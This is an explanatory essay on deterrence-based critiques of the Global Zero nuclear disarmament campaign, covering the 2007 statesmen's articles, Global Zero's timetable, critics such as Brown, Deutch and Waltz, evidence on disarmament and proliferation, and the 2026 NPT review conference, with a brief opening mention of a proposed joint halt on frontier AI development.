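# Deterrence-based critiques of Global Zero and what they imply for mutual restraint on AI

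## What did Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn propose, and who objected?

Global Zero is a campaign that began in Paris in December 2008 and sought the phased, verified elimination of all nuclear weapons. Writers also use the name for the wider movement that grew up after January 2007, when four retired American statesmen called for a world free of nuclear weapons. The goal, nuclear zero, means that no state possesses an assembled nuclear weapon. Many of the movement's critics argued that nuclear weapons deter attacks by threatening the attacker with ruin, and that a world that gave them up would lose that protection. Their question of what happens when rivals give up a decisive capability together also bears on a newer proposal that rival states jointly halt or tightly cap the development of the most capable AI systems.

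The goal of eliminating nuclear weapons was already old in 2007. The United Nations official Randy Rydell, in *The Future of Nuclear Arms*, traced it from the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, to the Reykjavik summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed it. The journalist J. Peter Scoblic (2008), in *Disarmament Redux*, described complete disarmament as a long-standing taboo in Washington's foreign policy establishment, where the word had been tainted since Soviet propagandists took it up early in the Cold War. The 2007 proposal was new because of who made it. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, William Perry had been Bill Clinton's defence secretary, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

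### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain. The Federation of American Scientists, which works on nuclear policy, explained this in everyday terms in *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*: if you try to grab something, I have to be able to hurt you enough to make the grab a bad deal. During the Cold War, a Soviet leader considering destroying New York had to expect to lose Moscow.

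The threat of retaliation works only if the defender has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalled that US planners helped secure this capability by spreading out the Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one.

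A nuclear-armed state can also promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. The United States has made such a promise to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons.

Latent capability is the people, materials and facilities that a state without nuclear weapons could use to build them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and two years later Schelling asked whether India "had the bomb". He thought people who asked this cared less about any weapon in storage than about India's ability to make one. He compared India to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In 2009 he wrote that a useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, a government could produce by what date.

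The last term is a legal one, Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges the parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. At the treaty's 2000 review conference, the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps to carry out the article. Whether it commits them to disarm or only to negotiate is disputed.

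### Four articles in the *Wall Street Journal*

The first article, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, appeared on 4 January 2007 and grew out of a conference at Stanford's Hoover Institution on the legacy of Reykjavik. Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn accepted that deterrence had worked and called nuclear weapons essential to international security during the Cold War, but argued that the end of the Cold War had made mutual deterrence between Washington and Moscow obsolete. They wrote that many other states still had reason to think about deterrence, but that relying on nuclear weapons for it was becoming more hazardous and less effective.

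They gave two main reasons. First, terrorists were increasingly likely to get hold of a bomb, and the logic of deterrence does not apply to terrorist groups. Second, new nuclear states were emerging. North Korea had just tested a weapon, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium. Such states would lack the safeguards against accident, misjudgment and unauthorised launch that the superpowers had built up gradually, partly by learning from mistakes that happened not to be fatal. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan later argued in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that if both reasons hold, the old two-sided standoff is no longer an option, and the real alternative to zero is a world with many more nuclear states.

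The article then listed eight steps:

- change the Cold War posture of deployed weapons to allow more warning time, and so reduce the danger of accidental or unauthorised use;
- keep cutting nuclear forces substantially in every state that has them;
- eliminate short-range weapons built for forward deployment;
- work with the Senate to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and get other key states to ratify it;
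- secure all weapons, weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium to the highest standard;
- bring uranium enrichment under control, while guaranteeing reactor fuel at a reasonable price;
- stop producing fissile material for weapons everywhere, and phase highly enriched uranium out of civil commerce;
- work harder to settle the regional conflicts that give rise to new nuclear powers.

A government that opposed zero could still carry out every item on this list. Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn knew this, but argued that other countries would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal, or the goal as realistic or possible without the steps. They added that non-nuclear states had grown sceptical that the nuclear powers meant to honour the NPT, and that a joint commitment to zero would strengthen the effort to stop North Korea and Iran. If declaring the goal does not change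 how other governments behave, the eight steps can be taken without it.

*Toward a Nuclear-Free World* followed a year later. It was more practical and addressed mainly to the United States and Russia, which held close to 95 per cent of the world's warheads. The four men asked the two governments to extend the monitoring provisions of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty before they lapsed in December 2009, give leaders more time to decide on a launch, discard leftover plans for massive attack, and cooperate on missile defence. To show the danger of error, they cited an incident in August 2007, when an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country and nobody knew for 36 hours that the warheads were missing. They also called for an international consensus on how to deter or respond to secret attempts to break out of agreements, but did not say what the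 response should be. They compared zero to the top of a very tall mountain that was not yet visible, and proposed climbing to a point from which people could see it.

The two later articles contain most of the qualifications. The four men's Nuclear Security Project reprinted them with the others in *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. In "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", published in January 2010, the four called for more money for the American weapons laboratories and for a reliable arsenal "so long as other countries have these weapons". They relied on the findings of a congressional commission that Perry had led with another former defence secretary, James Schlesinger. The commission had also concluded that the conditions for eliminating nuclear weapons did not exist, and that creating those conditions would take "a fundamental transformation of the world political order". Schlesinger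 attributed the idea of abolition to American utopianism and parochialism.

In March 2011 the four addressed deterrence directly, arguing that nuclear weapons had been useful only against the most catastrophic dangers. The weapons had not prevented the Soviet moves into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Berlin crises, or the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Yet the four accepted that America must keep a stockpile while nuclear weapons exist, both to deter nuclear attack and to reassure allies. They also accepted that American and Russian cuts would have to be limited if other states built up their forces, and that some countries would go on seeing nuclear weapons as relevant to their security until someone dealt with the regional conflicts around them. "A world without nuclear weapons will not simply be today's world minus nuclear weapons," they wrote. These qualifications bring the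 four much closer to their critics. The two sides still disagreed about whether declaring the goal helps at all, and whether a world that reached it would be safe.

### A president's speech and a campaign with a date

The articles, Barack Obama's speech in Prague and the Global Zero campaign asked for different things, but critics often answered them as though they were one proposal. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, for example, dealt with "abolitionists" in general in *Une fausse bonne idée*.

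In *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, delivered on 5 April 2009, Obama (2009) committed the United States to seek "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He said this would not happen quickly, "perhaps not in my lifetime", and that until then the United States would keep an arsenal able to deter any adversary and protect its allies. For the near term he promised familiar arms control measures: a new treaty with Russia by the end of the year, ratification of the test ban, a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and an effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. He also wanted real and immediate consequences for states that broke the NPT or left it without cause. The speech did not set a date for reaching zero or outline an agreement to get there.

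Jessica Sleight (2023), a former colleague of Global Zero's co-founders, Bruce Blair and Matt Brown, recalled in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* that they believed disarmament needed both work inside government and a public movement. At its launch in Paris, Global Zero (2008) presented a hundred political, military, business and civic leaders who had signed a call for a binding, verifiable agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons "by a date certain". It also published a poll it had commissioned in 21 countries, in which 76 per cent of respondents favoured such an agreement, including 77 per cent of Americans and 69 per cent of Russians. The poll question specified that all countries would be monitored, so respondents were judging an agreement that had already solved the monitoring problem, which is much easier to support.

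In June 2009, the action plan of Global Zero (2009) set a timetable. The United States and Russia would negotiate cuts to 1,000 warheads each by 2018. They would then cut to 500 each by 2021, provided that every other nuclear state first froze its stockpile and then made proportional cuts. By 2023, governments would negotiate and ratify a final accord to halve all arsenals by 2025 and eliminate them by 2030. Inspectors would have the right to visit sites without notice.

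*A Skeptic's Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (Brookings, 2016) gives estimates for late 2009 of 13,000 warheads for Russia, 9,400 for the United States and fewer than 1,000 for the other seven nuclear states combined. The plan's first cut, to 1,000 each for Russia and the United States, would therefore have removed about 87 per cent of the world's warheads. The planners pointed out that the two countries had already destroyed more than 40,000 in the previous twenty years, twice what the plan required. That fairly answers doubts about whether governments can dismantle warheads on such a scale, but it helps little with the final step, which has no precedent. The last accord would enter into force only when all "nuclear capable" countries had ratified it, so a single refusal could stop it. The planners also conceded that each nation would first judge whether zero served its own interests.

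The plan fell behind schedule, and Global Zero moved the end point to 2045. In that later version, Russia and the United States still started from more than 5,000 warheads each. Global Zero suspended operations at the end of 2023, citing financial uncertainty.

### The critics

The proposal drew hostile reactions at once. In February 2007 *Ghost Dance at the Apocalypse*, an editorial in the US Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, conceded that nuclear weapons carry tremendous risks but held that deterrence had proven effective. Specialists were slower to object. Schelling complained in 2009 that hardly any of the analyses he had come across openly questioned the goal. He named just two exceptions, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Harold Brown and John Deutch and a paper by the political scientist Charles Glaser. The best-known exchange came in 2010, when Kenneth Waltz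 argued against Sagan in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in *The National Interest*.

| Critic | Position | Date and text | Main objection | Deep cuts short of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Brown and John Deutch | Former defence secretary; former deputy defence secretary and CIA director | November 2007, "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy" | An American pledge would not sway states that want the bomb | Yes, to the lowest number that deterrence needs |
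| Charles Glaser | Political scientist | October 2008, "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" | A disarmed world could be unstable | His title points to doubts about very small arsenals too |
| Thomas Schelling | Economist and strategist | Autumn 2009, "A world without nuclear weapons?" | Crises would become races to rebuild | Yes; he thought drastic reductions made sense |
| Bruno Tertrais | Researcher at a French strategic institute | April 2010, essay in *The Washington Quarterly* | The goal is unrealistic and could add to nuclear dangers | Wary; an American total of 1,000 might tempt China to build up |
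| Kenneth Waltz | Theorist of international relations | 2010, debate with Sagan | Zero would remove a cause of peace and invite cheating | Yes, down to a second-strike capability |

"Deterrence realists" is a convenient label for these people, not a name they shared. Waltz was an academic realist who explained how states behave by the dangers they pose to one another. Brown and Deutch had run large parts of the American defence establishment. Schelling favoured arms control but worried that nobody had thought through how a world without nuclear weapons would work. The French government, which Tertrais described as very sceptical of zero, was reducing its own arsenal at the time.

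They also disagreed on policy. Waltz thought that new nuclear states behave as cautiously as old ones, whereas Brown and Deutch wanted every effort made to limit the spread of the bomb. There was also less agreement on reductions than the table's last column suggests. Brown and Deutch wrote that the number of weapons needed for deterrence was "likely to be considerably below" the American stockpile of more than 8,000. The FAS rebuttal expressed doubt that they had a 99 per cent cut in mind, and estimated that deterrence required ten weapons, or twenty to be on the safe side.

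## Would an American commitment to zero slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Harold Brown and John Deutch published "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy" in November 2007, ten months after the first article by Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn. They argued that a government that wants nuclear weapons believes the weapons will make it safer. An American declaration about the distant future does not remove the dangers that government faces, so it "will have no direct effect on changing this calculus". They then broadened the claim, arguing that "nothing that the U.S. does to its nuclear posture" would directly change it, and that such steps would not persuade North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan or Israel to give up their programmes either. If the goal does nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, any harm at all counts against it. Brown and Deutch saw a risk to deterrence, which they thought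 still contributed to American security and international stability.

Many officials shared this view. Christopher Chyba, a Princeton professor who had worked on Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff, collected several examples in *Time for a Systematic Analysis*, which he wrote for Arms Control Today shortly before Obama took office. In 2004 the secretaries of state, defence and energy had told Congress that proliferation by rogue states "marches forward independently of the U.S. nuclear program". Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, also thought American nuclear policy irrelevant to Iran and North Korea, but his reason was that they wanted power and prestige. That motive supports Brown and Deutch's argument less well than the one they relied on. A state that arms out of fear of its neighbour has little reason to care how Washington describes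 its long-term aims, but a weapon's prestige could fall if the great powers started treating it as something to get rid of.

Brown and Deutch denied that American policy would have a "direct effect" on such a government's calculations or "directly influence" them. That does not rule out an indirect effect, which is what supporters of zero mostly had in mind.

### How the goal was supposed to work

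In a speech in Berlin in June 2008, Nunn said that stopping the spread of the bomb takes the cooperation of many governments, which the United States could not get "without the vision and hope" of a world that would someday end the nuclear threat. On this account, if Washington commits itself to disarm, states without nuclear weapons see the nuclear powers keeping their side of the NPT and become more willing to accept stricter inspections, tighten their export controls and support sanctions. Those measures make the bomb harder and more expensive to acquire. The argument does not depend on the commitment impressing North Korea's leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours reductions, quoted the foreign policy writer David Shorr, who expected cuts to bring more international pressure on Iran and North Korea but knew nobody who expected them to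 cause "a spontaneous change of heart" in either country.

Sagan thought he could already see this happening in 2010. That April, 46 countries agreed at a summit in Washington on measures to protect nuclear material from terrorists. In May, the conference that reviews the NPT every five years produced a final document, which the 2005 conference had failed to do. The UN Security Council also passed further sanctions on Iran, which Sagan credited partly to a new spirit of cooperation. But these events all fell within a few months, and much else had changed since 2005, including the American administration. The next review conference, in 2015, also fits his account badly, because it failed even though Obama was still president and still committed to zero. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, recalled that the United States itself blocked agreement,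 over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

A better example for the supporters is from 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term was ending and its members had to decide whether to extend it. The nuclear powers promised a test ban and a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, as part of a package that made the NPT permanent. Jayantha Dhanapala, who presided over the conference, later wrote that the extension succeeded largely because the test ban was close to adoption. The non-nuclear states traded an extension that the nuclear powers wanted for disarmament measures. But the trade was for particular treaties, with no date for zero, and the non-nuclear states could not repeat it because the NPT was now permanent.

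### The charge of inconsistency

FAS also criticized Brown and Deutch's reasoning as inconsistent. Defenders of the American arsenal often argue that it keeps Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from building their own weapons, which would mean it strongly influences other countries' nuclear decisions. Brown and Deutch held that it had no such influence on states that wanted the bomb. As FAS described their position, other countries' weapons drive American decisions, but American weapons are irrelevant to theirs. Brown and Deutch also did not explain why other states should forgo weapons that the United States could not do without. FAS thought Waltz, who believed that a world of many nuclear powers would be safer, was at least consistent.

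The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. The same arsenal can reassure a country it protects and make no difference to a country that fears something else. FAS itself explained that India and Pakistan are concerned with each other, and that Iran and North Korea may be arming against America's conventional forces. But someone who believes both things can no longer make the general claim that American nuclear posture has no bearing on proliferation, because it evidently matters to some countries.

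FAS also imagined North Korea starting a nuclear programme after the United States, Russia and China had decided to eliminate their weapons. It argued that China's advice to stop would carry special weight because China had just disarmed. That is plausible, but the influence comes from China disarming late in the process, so the example is weak evidence of what an American declaration would achieve at the start.

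FAS's reply on terrorism is stronger. Brown and Deutch had remarked in passing that American posture would not sway a terrorist group. FAS answered that terrorists would most likely get a bomb by stealing one, or the material for one, from a national weapons programme. Eliminating those programmes would therefore reduce the danger whatever the terrorists thought of it, though a declaration that left the programmes running would not.

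### Which states might respond

Chyba argued that both camps wrongly treated other countries as a single audience. He divided them into determined proliferators, allies that rely on American protection, the remaining states without nuclear weapons, and the existing nuclear powers.

Brown and Deutch's argument is strongest for determined proliferators, by which Chyba meant states making a serious effort to get the bomb or the ability to build it. Iran and North Korea pursued their programmes vigorously during the same years in which the United States cut its arsenal substantially and did little to modernise it. If anything, that correlation is the opposite of what supporters of disarmament would expect. It also gives no support to the Bush administration's hope, in its 2001 nuclear policy review, that American strength would deter such states from trying. Libya did give up its programme, and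 fear of American military power seems to have contributed, but Chyba found little evidence that nuclear weapons specifically had mattered.

These states probably fear America's conventional strength most. After the Gulf War of 1991, India's army chief reportedly concluded that nobody should "fight the Americans without nuclear weapons", and the three secretaries who wrote to Congress in 2004 thought that Iran and North Korea were responding more to advanced conventional weapons than to nuclear ones. CSBA's *Rethinking the Road to Zero*, a critique published in 2013 by a Washington defence research institute, described the dilemma this created for the disarmament movement. A Global Zero commission had recommended precision-guided conventional weapons and missile defences as a better way to deter regional aggressors, but weaker states fear those systems, so relying on them more could give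 such states further reason to seek the bomb. CSBA pointed to Pakistan, which was developing battlefield nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by India's stronger army. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities have probably strengthened the motive. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Karim Haggag, the director of the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that influential voices, including some world leaders, were promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. This evidence supports Brown and Deutch's view that a nuclear pledge does not address what drives these governments, though it also means that other American choices do affect them.

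American disarmament might lead allies to build their own nuclear weapons. In 2007 an advisory board to the State Department called the nuclear umbrella the single most important reason many allies had renounced the bomb, and warned that weakening it could set off a "cascade" in East Asia and the Middle East. Eleven of its members counted 31 countries under the umbrella. A 2006 survey for the Pentagon found that the umbrella had become less critical to many countries since the Cold War, but that Australia, Japan, Turkey and NATO's newer members still saw it as essential. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, Bleek and Lorber (2014) found support for the idea that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. It is less clear whether the size of the arsenal behind the guarantee matters. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who led a research project on security guarantees, wrote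 in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* that allies tend to judge a guarantee by the quality of their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the channels for consultation. If he is right, deep cuts need not alarm them. Zero is a harder case, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot promise to use them, and Knopf's evidence comes from allies of a country that had thousands.

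The supporters' mechanism best fits the many NPT members that have no American guarantee and are unlikely to seek the bomb. These governments decide whether to enforce sanctions, control exports and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access. Several have tied such decisions to disarmament. South Africa had built and dismantled half a dozen nuclear weapons, and was thought to hold more than 300 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In 2005 it complained that the NPT was "not an à la carte menu", and that others were demanding new measures against proliferation while neglecting disarmament. It repeated the complaint in 2006, as governments discussed reducing civilian use of highly enriched uranium. In 2008 a commission advising the IAEA, chaired by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, warned that many states were reluctant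 to accept the Additional Protocol without further progress on disarmament.

Deepti Choubey of the Carnegie Endowment asked diplomats from 16 non-nuclear states which steps would best show that the nuclear powers were serious. They ranked the test ban and the treaty on fissile material first, followed by further cuts in stockpiles. Diplomats from Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan told her that progress on such measures would help them work with developing countries against proliferation. Australia and Japan were also among the allies that most valued the American nuclear umbrella, so at least some of their officials must have thought that such progress was compatible with it.

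This evidence consists mostly of officials' statements, which may not reflect their governments' real motives. A diplomat has nothing to lose by blaming American policy for a reluctance that really comes from cost or commercial interest. Chyba suspected that foreign ministries would be readier to cite Article VI than the energy or defence ministries that ran technical programmes, and he thought researchers had done too little to separate rhetoric from reality. He also reported that American ratification of the test ban was unlikely to produce further concessions directly, because non-nuclear states regarded it as long overdue in return for concessions they had already made.

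The existing nuclear powers' export controls and protection of nuclear material seemed to Chyba to depend little on American posture. The sharper dispute was over whether these states would follow American cuts or take advantage of them. CSBA argued that only cuts deep enough to narrow the gap with other arsenals would convince anyone, and that cuts of that size would tempt China to build up to parity. India might then respond to China, and Pakistan to India. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dismissed Chinese parity as conjecture, given Beijing's traditional doctrine of minimal deterrence, and held that China would never join arms control talks unless Russia and the United States cut further. China has since begun a large build-up despite that doctrine and without the deep American cuts that CSBA thought would tempt it.

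### What the tests found

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used data from 1945 to 2011 to test whether the size of the American arsenal was statistically related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave sensitive nuclear help to states without them, or how members of the UN Security Council voted on proliferation. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of these. The result held when he measured American nuclear forces in other ways and when he examined parts of the data separately. In his view, states decide these matters for other security, economic and political reasons, and American posture explains little once those are taken into account.

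This is good evidence against the idea that fewer American warheads mean fewer nuclear states, but weaker evidence against the four statesmen's argument. There are at most 67 yearly figures for the size of the American arsenal, which rose to more than 32,000 warheads in 1967 and then fell for decades. Many other things changed gradually over the same period, and few states ever acquired the bomb, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. More importantly, the supporters' argument is about whether other governments believe the nuclear powers intend to disarm, which a warhead count measures poorly. Security Council votes come closest to measuring the cooperation Sagan had in mind. But the Council has only fifteen members, five of them permanent members with nuclear weapons, and its votes do not show how readily states outside it accept inspections or control their exports.

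In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) tried to list every argument for and against a link between disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons, and sorted them under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The link could be direct, if the nuclear powers' weapons provoke others to arm, or indirect, if their failure to disarm makes other states less willing to enforce the NPT. Disarmament could also have the opposite effect, if it weakens security guarantees and drives allies to build their own weapons.

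Knopf found no argument on either side that covered every case. Critics often say that states arm against regional rivals and therefore ignore what the NPT's nuclear powers do. But sometimes the regional rival is one of those powers, as when Indian elites cite China's weapons to explain why India needed the bomb. Knopf thought fairness was the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. People who believe that someone has broken a bargain with them can react strongly, even against their own interest, so some governments may refuse to help enforce the treaty although they would be worse off if another state got the bomb. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would on balance strengthen the effort against proliferation, but that the impact was "likely to be modest".

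Critics pointed out that decades of cuts had brought no visible increase in cooperation. Knopf argued in reply that non-nuclear states pay less attention to warhead totals than to policies suggesting that the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons indefinitely. This protects the supporters' claim against findings like Kroenig's, but it also lets supporters explain away any disarmament step that fails to win cooperation by saying it was not convincing enough. Knopf's survey of arguments also cannot establish how large the effect is. Showing that the critics are sometimes wrong makes it likely that some link between disarmament and cooperation exists, but the link could be too small to justify any sacrifice.

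Case studies offer the supporters slightly more evidence. Ariel Levite examined nearly twenty cases since 1945 in which states turned back from nuclear weapons. He identified a norm against proliferation and the United States' restraint over its own nuclear forces as two of the factors that helped American efforts to persuade them. But while the American arsenal was shrinking, Argentina and Brazil moved away from the bomb and Iran and North Korea pursued it. A study of states that turned back also cannot show how often the same restraint failed to influence states that went ahead.

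Analysts disagree even about whether the number of nuclear states has grown since the Cold War ended. CSBA listed India, Pakistan and North Korea as states that had become nuclear powers since then, while American and Russian arsenals were shrinking. Scheinman (2021) considered roughly the same three decades and found no net increase, because South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired them. The counts differ because India and Pakistan had the capability before the Cold War ended but carried out their weapons tests in 1998. Scheinman called the outcome remarkable, given predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have the bomb. He attributed it partly to American security guarantees, the norm against proliferation and cooperation between the major powers, so his explanation partly supports both sides of the debate.

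### The record up to 2026

SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with about 23,000 in late 2009 by Brookings estimates. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States held around 83 per cent of those. No state joined the nine nuclear powers between those dates. Supporters of disarmament could take some encouragement from this, but critics could reply that North Korea built around 60 warheads over the same period, by SIPRI's estimate, and has enough material for at least 30 more.

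The long decline now seems to be ending. Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north, and by the end of the decade it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. Even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has today. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and that France would stop disclosing its size. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) pointed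 out that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

China's build-up supports the critics' case, since it came after the United States had reduced its forces, endorsed the goal of zero and played down the role of nuclear weapons. Supporters can answer that Washington never did much of what the four statesmen asked for. The Senate still has not ratified the test ban, no treaty on fissile material exists, and New START had no successor. Nobody can know how Beijing would have behaved if the United States had done these things. Critics likewise cannot know what would have happened after 2009 without Obama's speech in Prague. Iran might have faced weaker sanctions, or more states might have acquired nuclear weapons.

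The review conference held in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball reported that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

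The five nuclear powers in the NPT disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the review conference's draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that was removed or weakened, including references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and criticism of expanding arsenals. The negotiators also dropped the principle that making the NPT permanent in 1995 did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently. Most states managed to keep the language supporting the test ban.

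Many non-nuclear states were unhappy with the weakened text, but the conference failed because the parties disagreed over Iran's nuclear programme and the use of force against Iran. This favours Brown and Deutch. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, saw the same pattern as in 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also caused the deadlock. Chatham House thought another dispute might have prevented agreement if Iran had not. It also noted that the 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were near their Cold War peak, because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate. The outcome of these conferences is therefore weak evidence about whether disarmament wins support against proliferation.

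The supporters' prediction is about what happens afterwards. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if they neglected their own. Chatham House expected many governments to conclude that the five were no longer committed to anything in the treaty beyond keeping the bomb from others. If the indirect link is real, states should resist inspections or sanctions over the next few years, though it would be hard to tell whether they did so for this reason or out of anger over Iran.

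American allies have begun to look for other protection. Several European governments, including Germany's, want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement NATO's arrangements with the United States, and Macron has said that talks with Germany and Britain are under way. CIRGOM, a research group at Laval University in Quebec, reported that some states without nuclear weapons were discussing whether to acquire their own or host another country's. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that the 2026 American defence strategy contained no explicit commitment to extend deterrence to allies.

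These debates support the critics' warning that allies who lose confidence in the American umbrella will consider nuclear weapons other than America's. But disarmament did not cause the loss of confidence, since the United States still has thousands of warheads, is modernising its forces and plans to add new short-range weapons. SIPRI's director attributed much of the present insecurity to America's weakening relationships with its allies, as one would expect from Knopf's research on guarantees.

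## Have nuclear weapons kept the peace between major powers?

Brown and Deutch thought the goal of zero would do nothing to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz made a more serious charge in his 2010 debate with Sagan, writing that abolition would remove the cause of sixty-five years of peace and make the world "safe for the fighting of World War III". If he was right, even a perfectly verified agreement would be a mistake, because abolition itself would make major war more likely.

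### From doubt about victory to fear of annihilation

Waltz (1981) had set out the full argument three decades earlier in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He began by explaining why conventional deterrence so often fails. A government considering a conventional attack cannot know how the war will go, so it can hope for a good outcome. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although they believed their forces were quite evenly matched. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 made sense only if Germany defeated the Soviet Union and the Americans then tired of fighting and accepted a compromise. Sane leaders could take such risks because they expected that even defeat would come late and do limited damage.

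Waltz wrote that in a nuclear world a country considering an attack does not know whether it will survive, whereas in a conventional world it is uncertain only about whether it will win. To be deterred, it does not need to forecast campaigns or compare armies. It only has to see that some of its cities might be destroyed, and whether it would lose two or ten hardly affects the decision. Waltz therefore worried little about the old problem that retaliation may be pointless once deterrence has failed, because an attacker that thinks the victim might retaliate anyway is still risking its survival.

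Waltz also argued that small forces are enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its population and at least half of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He thought a deterrent force had to look as though part of it would survive an attack, be able to wait out a false alarm, and be secure against accidental or unauthorised use. A poor country might manage with ten real weapons and ten dummies, because an attacker would have to locate every weapon and be certain of having done so. In 1962, American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not promise 100 per cent.

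This is why Waltz could accept very deep cuts and still reject zero. He thought relations between nuclear powers stay the same as long as each keeps a second-strike capability, but change completely below that level. He also expected former nuclear powers to cheat and to rush to rearm in a crisis, but his main objection did not depend on either. The same reasoning led him to welcome a slow spread of the bomb to new states. In "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012), he argued that an Iranian arsenal would balance Israel's and make the Middle East more stable. In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called Waltz's debate with Sagan an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time while Sagan "has to be right just once".

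In 1981 Waltz credited the peace to nuclear weapons and to there being only two superpowers, each of which knew who the danger was and could judge the other's strength fairly well. By 2010 he credited the weapons alone. The peace outlasted the Soviet Union, which is some evidence that he was right to drop the other cause. But for much of the time since, the United States has been so much stronger than any other country that no rival could have hoped to win even a conventional war against it.

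### Kargil and Hitler

In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan called nuclear weapons "a dangerous deterrent" and said that living with them had been a perilous necessity, but he thought Waltz exaggerated their deterrent effect. Waltz had written that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another", and that this was the only proposition in social science to have passed every test. Sagan replied that India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers slipped into Indian-controlled territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and more than a thousand soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Sagan argued that nuclear weapons also helped cause the war, because Pakistan's generals believed their new arsenal would deter a large Indian response.

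Waltz's defenders can reply that India limited its response by not sending its army across the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir. Gerchicoff argues that nuclear deterrence is the most compelling explanation for the lack of a full-scale war, and treats Kargil as confirming Waltz. The evidence about Indian motives is thinner than this suggests. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) compared how two leading specialists explain India's restraint. S. Paul Kapur relied on V. P. Malik, then army chief, who said that political leaders wanted to win international support. Sumit Ganguly thought that foreign opinion could not have held back a government facing an angry public and an election. He inferred that Pakistan's arsenal must have done so, but admitted that no public statement proved it. Bailo and Goldsmith saw no way to decide between the two accounts.

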